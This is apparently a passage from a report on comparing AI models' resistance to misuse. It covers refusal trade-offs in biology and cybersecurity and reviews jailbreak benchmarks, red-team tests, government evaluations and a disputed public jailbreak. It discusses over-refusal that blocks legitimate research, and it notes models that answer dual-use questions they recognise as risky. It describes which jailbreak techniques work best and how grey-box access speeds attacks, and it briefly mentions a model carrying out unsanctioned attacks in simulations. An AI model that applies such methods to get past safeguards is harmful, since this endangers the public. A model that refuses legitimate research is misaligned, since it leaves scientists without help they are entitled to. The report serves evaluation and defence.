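Over-refusal rates also leave out refusals that the developer intended. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench tests biology skill using laboratory procedures from scientists who had carried them out. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which implies that it refused about 15% of the questions. A virologist might call those over-refusals, but OpenAI could regard them as successes because it trains its models to refuse some dual-use requests.

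Anthropic argues for caution in biology because it believes that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere, and that skilled attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A successful biological attack could be catastrophic, a much greater harm than the time a scientist loses to a refusal. OpenAI adds that an attacker would probably need repeated help with many steps, so refusing to help with some of them could stop the project.

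Marshall and colleagues argue for keeping most biology open, because only a tiny fraction of it could lead to a catastrophe. Broad blocks obstruct legitimate research, such as making live vaccines, which requires growing the pathogen they protect against. SecureBio also points out that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones and refuse far less. An attacker can therefore wait for a permissive model, though four months may be enough for developers and governments to prepare.

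Evidence on how much AI helps an attacker is mixed. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology-related laboratory work. However, many participants in both groups failed to finish, which made a real effect harder to detect, and today's models are more capable. Sehwag (2026) reports in *Introducing DualChem* that AI help raised chemistry graduates' scores on dual-use tasks from about 32% to 48%. The models in that study often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway, so better recognition of risk wouldn't be enough to produce the right refusals.

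In cybersecurity, refusals cause harm more quickly, because defenders need to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. With ordinary access, Astra completed 7.4% of OpenAI's red-teaming tasks, compared with 76.9% under Daybreak Blue. Vetted access can reduce that harm without giving everyone the same help, and SecureBio recommends a similar arrangement for dual-use biology. But OpenAI's biology programme is for organisations, so it may exclude independent researchers.

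The best balance therefore depends on who will use the model and what access they will have. A company building a homework app can count a refusal to troubleshoot a virus experiment as a success, but a vaccine laboratory should count it as a failure. The laboratory should also compare the models under the vetted access it would have.

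## Comparing models on outside tests run under the same conditions

Two companies almost never report results from the same test in their system cards, but outside testers can run the same test on both companies' models. Between July and December 2026, four organisations published comparisons of how well models resist misuse, each using a different measure. FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak, and Gray Swan estimates the chance that one attempt works. Artificial Analysis combines refusals and helpfulness in one score, and MLCommons measures how much less safe a model becomes under attack.

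### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, from July, compares Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The test uses 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are for technical details with little legitimate use, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half are less technical but have an obviously harmful purpose.

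Timm and colleagues attacked the models with 1,500 combinations of known techniques. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Trying every combination on every request would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers screened the combinations first. If a combination worked on at least 4 of 8 requests in a subject, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72, or 75%. The first screen loses few universal jailbreaks, since a combination that works on 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of failing it.

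The table counts every jailbreak that was universal in at least one subject.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were under 2% and 46%. An attacker who already knows which techniques tend to work would therefore pay much less than the table suggests.

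Without a jailbreak, all four models declined almost every chemistry and explosives request, even when FAR.AI asked ten times, so a test using only plain requests would have missed most of this.

### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

The $58 is the amount FAR.AI spent on the random search against Grok 4.5, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. Judging from the averages, FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

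Timm and colleagues also estimate how much an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would spend. This attacker tests random combinations on 8 requests each, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that proves universal. The estimate is higher if most of the successful jailbreaks are versions of one trick, because an attacker trying random combinations is less likely to find a single weakness than any one of ten.

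| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 |
| Biological weapons | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The prices depend heavily on the method. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives the cost as $24, not $206. The lower figure makes cybersecurity Grok's weakest subject, while the higher one makes it the most expensive subject in which FAR.AI found a jailbreak. An attacker who skipped the 8-request screen would pay $954. The models stayed in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the prices. All the prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

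According to the launch statement, $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every subject. The technical report doesn't support a claim that broad, because it counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one subject, and none was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower limit. None of the 1,000 random combinations worked, so by the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work. An attacker would need to try at least 333 combinations on average to find one that works. But there are more than 100 million possible combinations, so a 0.3% success rate would mean more than 300,000 working jailbreaks.

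The limit is also the same for every subject in which FAR.AI found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini. It doesn't change when the attacker skips the screen, although skipping the screen makes FAR.AI's other estimates roughly 5 to 11 times higher. The limit therefore reflects how far FAR.AI searched, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

### What the leaderboard could miss

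FAR.AI counted an attack as successful only if three automated graders all passed the answer. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, this method wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. In biology, it missed 33%.

A grader that missed a third of successes would score a perfect biology jailbreak at 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Missed successes can't fully explain the lack of universal biology jailbreaks, though, because FAR.AI found ten on an older model, Grok 4.3. It also found universal jailbreaks for explosives, where the graders missed 27% of successes. At that rate a perfect jailbreak would score only 73%, so the graders probably recognise answers to the strongest attacks more easily. Still, finding none in biology is less reassuring than finding none in cybersecurity, where the graders missed only 11%.

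The good results for OpenAI and Anthropic probably aren't due to the graders missing successful jailbreaks. People checked 100 randomly chosen answers from GPT-5.5 and 100 from Claude Opus 4.7, and after a second review found no successful jailbreaks.

Comparing Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 shows why the results for each subject matter. The expert's combinations produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, they produced about as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

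FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied in this test, but one could be much weaker than the other against an adaptive attacker.

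### The chance that one attempt works

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models and many more of them. It had 78 model reports by early December, and its tests of chemical and biological misuse each include 54 models. The score is the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, and the attacks include both single-turn and multi-turn ones. These are the results for three models released in November:

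| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Attempts on Gemini 4 Neon succeeded about four times as often as attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra in chemistry, and about twice as often in biology. The two OpenAI models were much closer, 0.4 percentage points apart in biology. A tester would need roughly 14,000 independent attempts on each model to show that such a small gap wasn't due to chance.

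Low success rates also add up when an attacker keeps trying. If attempts were independent, ten attempts in chemistry would break Astra at least once about 13% of the time and Neon about 44% of the time.

To add a Claude model to this comparison, a reader would need to take both of its rates from the same two tests and check when Gray Swan measured them. The date matters because changes to a model's classifiers, like those Anthropic made to Fable 5's during the summer, can quickly make a result out of date.

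Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It collects attacks through public contests, which have paid more than $1 million in prizes. Most techniques in FAR.AI's test came from public sources, but the researchers adapted them because developers tend to block exact copies.

### The November contest

Gray Swan's latest contest ran from November 16 to 27. Its 4,508 contestants sent about 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 157,308 of those messages (2.8%) broke a model. Of the 24 models ranked, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of messages succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. The models were anonymous, so contestants couldn't choose targets by reputation.

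Even at a rate of only 0.3%, GPT-6.1 Terra gave in roughly 650 times, if each model received an equal share of the messages.

Contest rates aren't a good guide to the chance that a skilled attacker succeeds, because they count every message, including clumsy ones and those that only set up a later attack. About three-quarters of the contestants had no breaks, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 each. Many of those breaks probably repeated a trick that had already worked. A model's rate could therefore depend partly on whether a few good contestants found a reusable trick for it early on.

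For the same reason, the contest rates and the benchmark rates shouldn't be combined in one ranking. GPT-6.1 Terra's 0.3% rate in the contest doesn't show that it is harder to break than GPT-6.2 Astra, whose rate in the chemistry test was 1.4%.

Gray Swan also works with companies whose models it ranks. OpenAI, for example, published Gray Swan's prompt injection results for GPT-6 Astra. The tracker's December 2 update added prompt injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan may be ranking one of its own products. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy with its methodology, and readers should check there who pays for the tests and whether a developer can see, delay or block a result.

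### A score that rewards helpfulness too

A model could come first in FAR.AI's or Gray Swan's test by refusing everything. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, guards against this by testing models on both harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. It combines four evaluations based on public tests with a fifth that Artificial Analysis developed to check whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques. The index covered 56 models at launch.

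The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, self-harm and child abuse. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends on context. A model that writes propaganda on request could therefore get a high score.

The score is an average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with refusals counting for more. Changing the weight can change which of two models ranks first. In this invented example, refusals count either the same as answers or three times as much.

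| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score with equal weights | Score with refusals weighted 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 80% | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| B | 92% | 95% | 93.5 | 92.8 |

Model B scores higher when the two rates are weighted equally, but model A scores higher when refusals count three times as much. With the heavier weight, a model that refused everything would still score 75, so readers should also look at the two rates separately.

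How a test scores blocked prompts also matters. One of the five evaluations, FORTRESS-AA, appears to be based on FORTRESS, a test by Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. FORTRESS scores the harm in answers to dangerous prompts and counts refusals of 500 harmless ones. If a provider's filter blocks a prompt before the model can respond, a dangerous prompt gets a harm score of zero, and a harmless one isn't counted as a refusal. A provider whose filter blocked every prompt would therefore get a perfect result on both measures.

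If Artificial Analysis kept this rule, FORTRESS-AA would favour products with aggressive filters, such as Fable 5 at launch, when nearly every biology question triggered a classifier. A reader should check how the index counts blocked prompts before treating a high score as evidence that a model is both safe and useful.

Artificial Analysis keeps the launch results in its article but updates the live leaderboard, so a quoted score needs a date. Some of the index's industry partners make or sell AI models. Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop its list of risks, and other supporters include Gray Swan, Cisco and Scale.

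### The same request with and without a jailbreak

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, left out closed models because their terms of service may forbid jailbreak attacks and because it wanted to control who could store its prompts. The benchmark therefore can't help anyone choose between GPT and Claude, but it separates how often a model gives harmful help without a jailbreak from how much a jailbreak increases that rate. A single attack success rate combines the two.

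The researchers sent each model 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, first plainly and then with known single-turn jailbreaks. They define the resilience gap as the difference between the two rates of safe answers. Across all eight models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The table shows some of the results by type of harm.

| Type of harm | Unsafe answers without a jailbreak | Unsafe answers with one | Gap in percentage points |
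|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Violent crime | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |

The subjects that models refused most reliably had the largest gaps between plain requests and jailbreaks. With plain requests, the models were about 13 times as likely to give unsafe sexual content as unsafe answers about violent crime. With jailbreaks, the two rates were almost the same. The violent crime rate for plain requests is very uncertain, though, because it is based on only 3 unsafe answers out of 192 (1.56%).

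The plain requests aren't typical of ordinary use either. The researchers kept only requests that at least 2 of 12 models had answered unsafely in an earlier screening, then favoured those that most models handled safely. This left room for jailbreaks to turn safe answers into unsafe ones, but it also means that 11.08% doesn't estimate how often these models fail on harmful requests in general.

### When an attack seems to make a model safer

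The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models. One of those, a Qwen model, helped generate one of the attacks, so its gap may be too large. Among the five larger models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without.

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations. The model may have failed to understand a disguised request, or refused because it recognised the jailbreak. The grader may also have misread an unusual answer. The data don't show which explanation is right, and only some of them would mean the model is safer in practice.

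A model can have a small gap and still resist misuse poorly. If it gave harmful answers to half of all requests, with or without a jailbreak, its gap would be zero. MLCommons therefore bases its grades on the rate of unsafe answers, not the gap. The top grade requires a rate of 0.1% or less, and the other grades depend on how the model's rate compares with that of a fixed reference model. A "Good" grade means the rate was 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference model's, so it can't be compared with a percentage from another test.

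DeepSeek-V4-Pro's negative gap is compatible with FAR.AI's test in May, when a jailbreak copied from social media worked every time. MLCommons averaged the results of 11 techniques, while an attacker can pick the best one. Across the eight models, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks based on wrappers and schemas 32.8%. The other categories ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. FAR.AI also concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, which are only a small part of the MLCommons test. A buyer worried about a determined attacker should give FAR.AI's result more weight.

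The grader is the benchmark's biggest weakness. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because a grader with those rates would flag at least 37.9% of any model's answers as unsafe, and this one flagged 18.65% under attack. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than the rest, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the results.

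Nine people labelled the first 40 answers, but only one person labelled each of the remaining 819, so the human labels are also limited evidence. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the unsafe rates as precise. They haven't published results for each model by type of harm because they can't yet give reliable margins of error.

### A model that needed no jailbreak

Resistance to jailbreaks matters little if a model complies with harmful requests that don't use one. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request in the test without a jailbreak, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models complied with almost none on extreme topics.

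FAR.AI ran both this study and the leaderboard, but the leaderboard wouldn't have revealed the problem because it covers only weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. The Safety Index deliberately leaves out manipulation. MLCommons has categories for hate and violent crime but doesn't test persuasion separately. Gray Swan lists harmful manipulation among its risk areas, so its tracker is the best place to look for newer results.

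The study shows why a comparison should start with plain requests about the particular harm in question, even though most leading models easily pass such tests in other subjects. It is from February and doesn't show how Gemini 4 would respond.

### Where the rankings agree

The tests have few models in common. FAR.AI's leaderboard and the MLCommons benchmark share none, and the Gray Swan figures above are for models that came out after FAR.AI's test. Any agreement between the results is therefore mostly about companies rather than individual models.

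FAR.AI found OpenAI's model harder to break than Google's in July, and Gray Swan found the same for newer models in November. OpenAI also did better than Google in the persuasion study and in Cisco's tests of older models. Four tests with different attacks and subjects are reasonable evidence that OpenAI's safeguards have been stronger than Google's for some time, but they can't show whether a particular new Gemini model is still behind.

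The tests aren't fully independent of one another, however. FAR.AI, MLCommons and Artificial Analysis all rely largely on known jailbreak techniques, so a model trained against those techniques could do well on all three tests and still be vulnerable to a new technique. Gray Swan's contests are a better check for that vulnerability because people can invent attacks and adapt them.

| | What counts as success for the attacker | Attacks | Are harmless requests part of the score? |
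|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | One jailbreak works on at least 75% of a subject's requests | Fixed combinations of known techniques | No |
| Gray Swan | One attempt works | Single-turn and multi-turn attacks, many from contests | No |
| Artificial Analysis | The model doesn't refuse a harmful request | Plain requests and common techniques | Yes |
| Maple and colleagues | One answer is unsafe | 11 known single-turn techniques | No |

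These differences explain much of the disagreement about how far apart the models are. FAR.AI's cost figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 50 times its figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Gray Swan's break rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon differ by a factor of two to four. Google may have improved its safeguards between the two Gemini models, but FAR.AI's 75% rule also exaggerates differences near the threshold. If the best attack works on 80% of requests to one model and 70% of requests to another, the models are fairly close when measured by the share of attempts that succeed, but FAR.AI's rule counts a universal jailbreak only for the first.

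FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's results also differ on which subject is better protected. In FAR.AI's random search, biology was the only subject in which Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both withstood the attacks. In Gray Swan's tests, all three November models were easier to break in biology than in chemistry. The two groups used different models and requests, and FAR.AI's graders missed more successful attacks in biology than in any other subject, which would make the models look more resistant in biology. FAR.AI's experts also disagreed more about whether the chemistry requests were clearly harmful, so some of those requests may have been easier for a model to answer.

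FAR.AI's test and the Safety Index are most likely to give different results for models with strict filters. Fable 5, which has such filters, tied for first place in FAR.AI's test, which doesn't penalise false refusals. In the Safety Index, it could lose points for refusing harmless questions, unless the scoring ignores blocked prompts. A lower place there could mean that Fable is less useful for legitimate work rather than easier to jailbreak.

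## Using findings from government testers, hired red teams and public claims

FAR.AI and Gray Swan can rank models because they attack each one under the same rules. Government testers, hired red teams and members of the public usually attack a single product, with whatever time and access they have. Their findings can rarely be used to rank models, but they can reveal weaknesses that a benchmark would miss.

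An expert team can spend days on one model, study why each attack failed and keep trying until it completes a whole task. Some teams also get access that ordinary users don't. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails and access to its safety monitors for work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent in 2025. Anthropic let UK and US government researchers test its classifiers as well as its Claude models.

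The same advantages make the results hard to compare. Suppose a team breaks one model in 5 hours with access to its safeguard policies, and another in 10 hours without such access. The times don't show which model would take an ordinary attacker longer to break. Developers also try to fix reported flaws before release, so a finding may describe a version the public never used. These testers also aren't trying to rank models. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025) gives two aims for its work with developers: helping governments understand AI's risks and helping developers secure their systems.

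### AISI's findings on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. The six-hour figure predates several updates OpenAI made to the safeguards, and AISI couldn't verify the final fix.

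AISI later found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6. Citing OpenAI's system card, the security company Penligent reports that these jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also seemed to preserve the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks that AISI reported before release, but AISI expected more red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

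FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol in July, after those fixes. Both results make sense if publicly known techniques no longer worked but an expert team with inside information could still invent new ones.

How long a team takes to find a jailbreak depends partly on luck. Suppose a team is equally likely to find one in any hour of work, and needs 5 hours on average. It would succeed within the first hour about 18% of the time, and take more than 10 hours about 14% of the time. If a team searched each model only once, and took 4 hours on one and 7 on another, that would be very weak evidence that the second is more robust.

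### Five hours for biology, ten minutes for other harms

Much larger gaps exist, even within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, by AISI researcher Davies (2025), gives examples of how long the institute's team needed to jailbreak various unnamed models.

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of harm, on the same model | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | 30 |
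| The developer, among the latest models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | 10 |
| The release date, six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | Over 40 |

In the first row, the 5 hours is for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, and the 10 minutes is for other harmful requests. Davies calls time a rough measure, and these are individual examples, not averages. Still, in these examples the type of harm made three times as much difference as the developer did.

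Davies attributes the gap to where companies focus their effort. They build classifiers and add training to prevent a few kinds of severe misuse, and they protect much less against other kinds. A model's general ability seems to matter far less. In a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

A single robustness score hides this unevenness. Suppose a tester measures ten kinds of harm. Model A takes 5 hours to break on biology and 10 minutes on each of the other nine, an average of 39 minutes. Model B takes an hour on each of the ten. Model B has the better average and is the better choice for someone worried about harassment or fraud, but someone worried about biological weapons should prefer model A, which takes five times as long to break on biology.

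Uneven protection across subjects also helps explain why a system card can describe a model as robust, yet people post harmful answers from it on social media within days. The card may report results on biology, while the posts are about a subject that the developer protected less.

Davies gave the talk in December 2025, and developers have since replaced the models, but the pattern has lasted. In July 2026, FAR.AI searched five models for universal biology jailbreaks and found them in all but Grok 4.5.

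AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, also from December 2025, covers two years of tests. The UK government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says testers could bypass every system's safeguards to some degree, and protection varied between companies. Computer Weekly adds that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. These findings show general progress but not which company has made the most.

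### Tests by the US government's AI centre

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its work includes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of both American and adversary systems.

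In 2025 the centre published a direct comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. DeepSeek's responded to 94% of malicious jailbreak prompts and the American models to 8%, according to GovConExec. The comparison was useful at the time for choosing between DeepSeek and an American model, but it doesn't help a reader choose among American models, because the 8% covers them as a group.

For 2026, NIST lists assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and a joint assessment with AISI. According to AISI, the joint assessment measures Kimi K3's cybersecurity capabilities. All four models come from Chinese developers, so these assessments don't compare Claude with GPT, for example.

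The centre also tests American models, but mostly out of public view. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the centre agreed to examine models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and developers can supply models with reduced safeguards. Tests of such models don't show how well the released versions resist misuse.

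### GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a test much closer to ordinary misuse. In April 2026, its investigators covertly used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to try to plan attacks. GAO published the results in November in its report *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814). All four platforms produced feasible plans, each in under 12 hours.

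The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO was concerned that the platforms could turn existing information into a workable plan within hours, when the same work might otherwise take weeks or months.

GAO's investigation provides better evidence of real danger than most jailbreak tests, because GAO judged whole plans and had experts help check them. The investigators also had to deal with account suspensions, which a test of single answers can easily leave out.

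The results don't show which product did worst. GAO calls the platforms A, B, C and D, and doesn't say publicly which product is which. Knowing the names would help only a little, because the investigators succeeded in every test and the platforms didn't all face the same task. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a homemade bomb scenario and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid, and ran each test only once.

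Four successes in four attempts also don't give a reliable success rate, although they show that these attacks were possible. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance could be as low as 47% and still produce four out of four about one time in 20. Each platform had only one attempt, so by the same standard the chance for any single platform could be as low as 5%.

GAO ran its tests before Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 4 came out, and all four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for explosives on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in its July test, which gives the companies' claim some support. But FAR.AI used fixed attacks, and GAO's investigators needed only one plan. Someone who spent 12 hours adapting to the model's answers might still get further than FAR.AI's attacks did.

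### Four hired red teams and GPT-6 Astra

GAO's investigators worked as outsiders, whereas OpenAI gave the four private organisations that tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra a testing API with feedback on which stages of the safeguards had blocked an attack. Testers call this grey-box access because it falls between black-box access, where they see only what a customer sees, and white-box access, where they can inspect the whole system.

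Suppose a product has three layers of defence, and one in ten variations of an attack gets past each layer. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked would need about 1,000 tries on average. A tester with grey-box access who can see which layer stopped the attack, and can adjust for one layer without undoing the others, would need about 30. Finding nothing with grey-box access is therefore better evidence of robustness than finding nothing without it. A jailbreak that testers find in a few hours with this access could also take an ordinary attacker much longer.

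None of the four organisations found a qualifying jailbreak. To qualify, an attack first had to obtain help that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI then measured how much ability the model lost under the attack. For cybersecurity, it used a small part of ExploitBench to screen attacks, then the full benchmark to help rate their severity. An attack that produced forbidden answers but left the model too impaired to write a working exploit might not have qualified.

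The result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's own discovery of new jailbreaks for Astra, especially since many of OpenAI's internal testers had even more inside information.

OpenAI set the criteria, collected the attack records and published the outcome in its own card. It doesn't name the four organisations there or say how many hours they worked, what they were paid or whether they could publish independently. Without the hours, a reader can't tell whether "none found" followed a week of work or several months. OpenAI describes long-standing relationships with the testers, which help them learn how the safeguards work but could also make them reluctant to upset a regular client. They also have a reason to look hard, since a red team that never finds anything has little to offer clients.

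Different people attacked Astra and GPT-5.6, so comparing this result with AISI's success in every round against GPT-5.6 doesn't by itself show that Astra is far more robust. OpenAI's own jailbreak tests do support that conclusion. The card's section on jailbreak red-teaming has no AISI result for Astra, and AISI's list of red-team posts up to November 23 has no jailbreak test of it either. AISI's September post on Astra is about unsanctioned attacks that the model carried out in simulations, not about users misusing it.

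### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival developers can also test each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. To make the tests possible, both companies relaxed some safeguards outside their models, so the results are closer to model-level figures.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini, though not consistently. In one scenario, the Claude models did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. In another, they did better with reasoning off than on. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini in line with its own models but had concerns about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

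OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", partly because each company knew its own models much better. In a test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI also replayed conversations that its red-teamers had developed against particular OpenAI models, so Claude faced attacks designed for other models.

Neither company seems to have published a second round, and both have replaced all the models involved, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The arrangement is still attractive because a rival has the skill to find weaknesses and no commercial reason to hide them.

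### The disputed jailbreak of Fable 5

Public claims need the most checking because anyone can make one. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken its safeguards. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what appeared to be Fable's system prompt.

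Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. As SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports, the company said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks. A review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got dangerous help.

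The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. If Pliny got Fable to give answers that its training should have prevented, the model's own refusals failed, even if the classifiers worked. Anthropic counts an attack as a jailbreak only if it gets past the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By that standard, an answer about psychological manipulation wouldn't count, however harmful it was.

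Anthropic's point about the source of the answers is plausible. Flagged requests to Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and a user could easily mistake its answers for Fable's. The review of recent use is weaker evidence, since a jailbreak that got past the classifiers might also get past a review that relied on similar tools. The system prompt has no bearing on misuse, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them.

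### What would settle a public claim

Screenshots can't settle a dispute like this one. People can edit them, and they show the successes without the failed attempts. Better evidence would answer five questions:

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer? | Logs that identify the model behind each reply |
| Should the safeguards have blocked it? | The exact request, compared with the developer's published rules |
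| Does the method work again? | An independent tester's results from a new account, on new requests, with failures counted |
| Would the answer help an attacker? | An expert check for errors, and a comparison with search engines and weaker models |
| Does the claim still apply? | The date and product tested, and a repeat after any fix |

A claim can pass some of these checks and fail others. A method that works every time but produces only textbook chemistry would be a reliable way round a refusal, with little practical danger. Because an attacker needs to succeed only once, a method could be serious even if it produces something dangerous only once in 500 attempts.

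Publishing all this evidence would give attackers the method. A claimant can instead send it privately to a government tester or another trusted outsider, who can confirm the result without revealing the method. The HackerOne programme that Anthropic opened after the suspension also keeps reports private, but Anthropic then judges claims about its own product.

The number of public claims to have broken a model is a poor measure of its robustness. A famous new release attracts more attackers than an obscure one, and people have more reason to boast about breaking a model that its developer says is very hard to break.

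### Why Fable 5 went offline

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 on June 12, three days after its release. Anthropic attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers rather than to Pliny's posts. The researchers had found a way to make Fable identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable for everyone.

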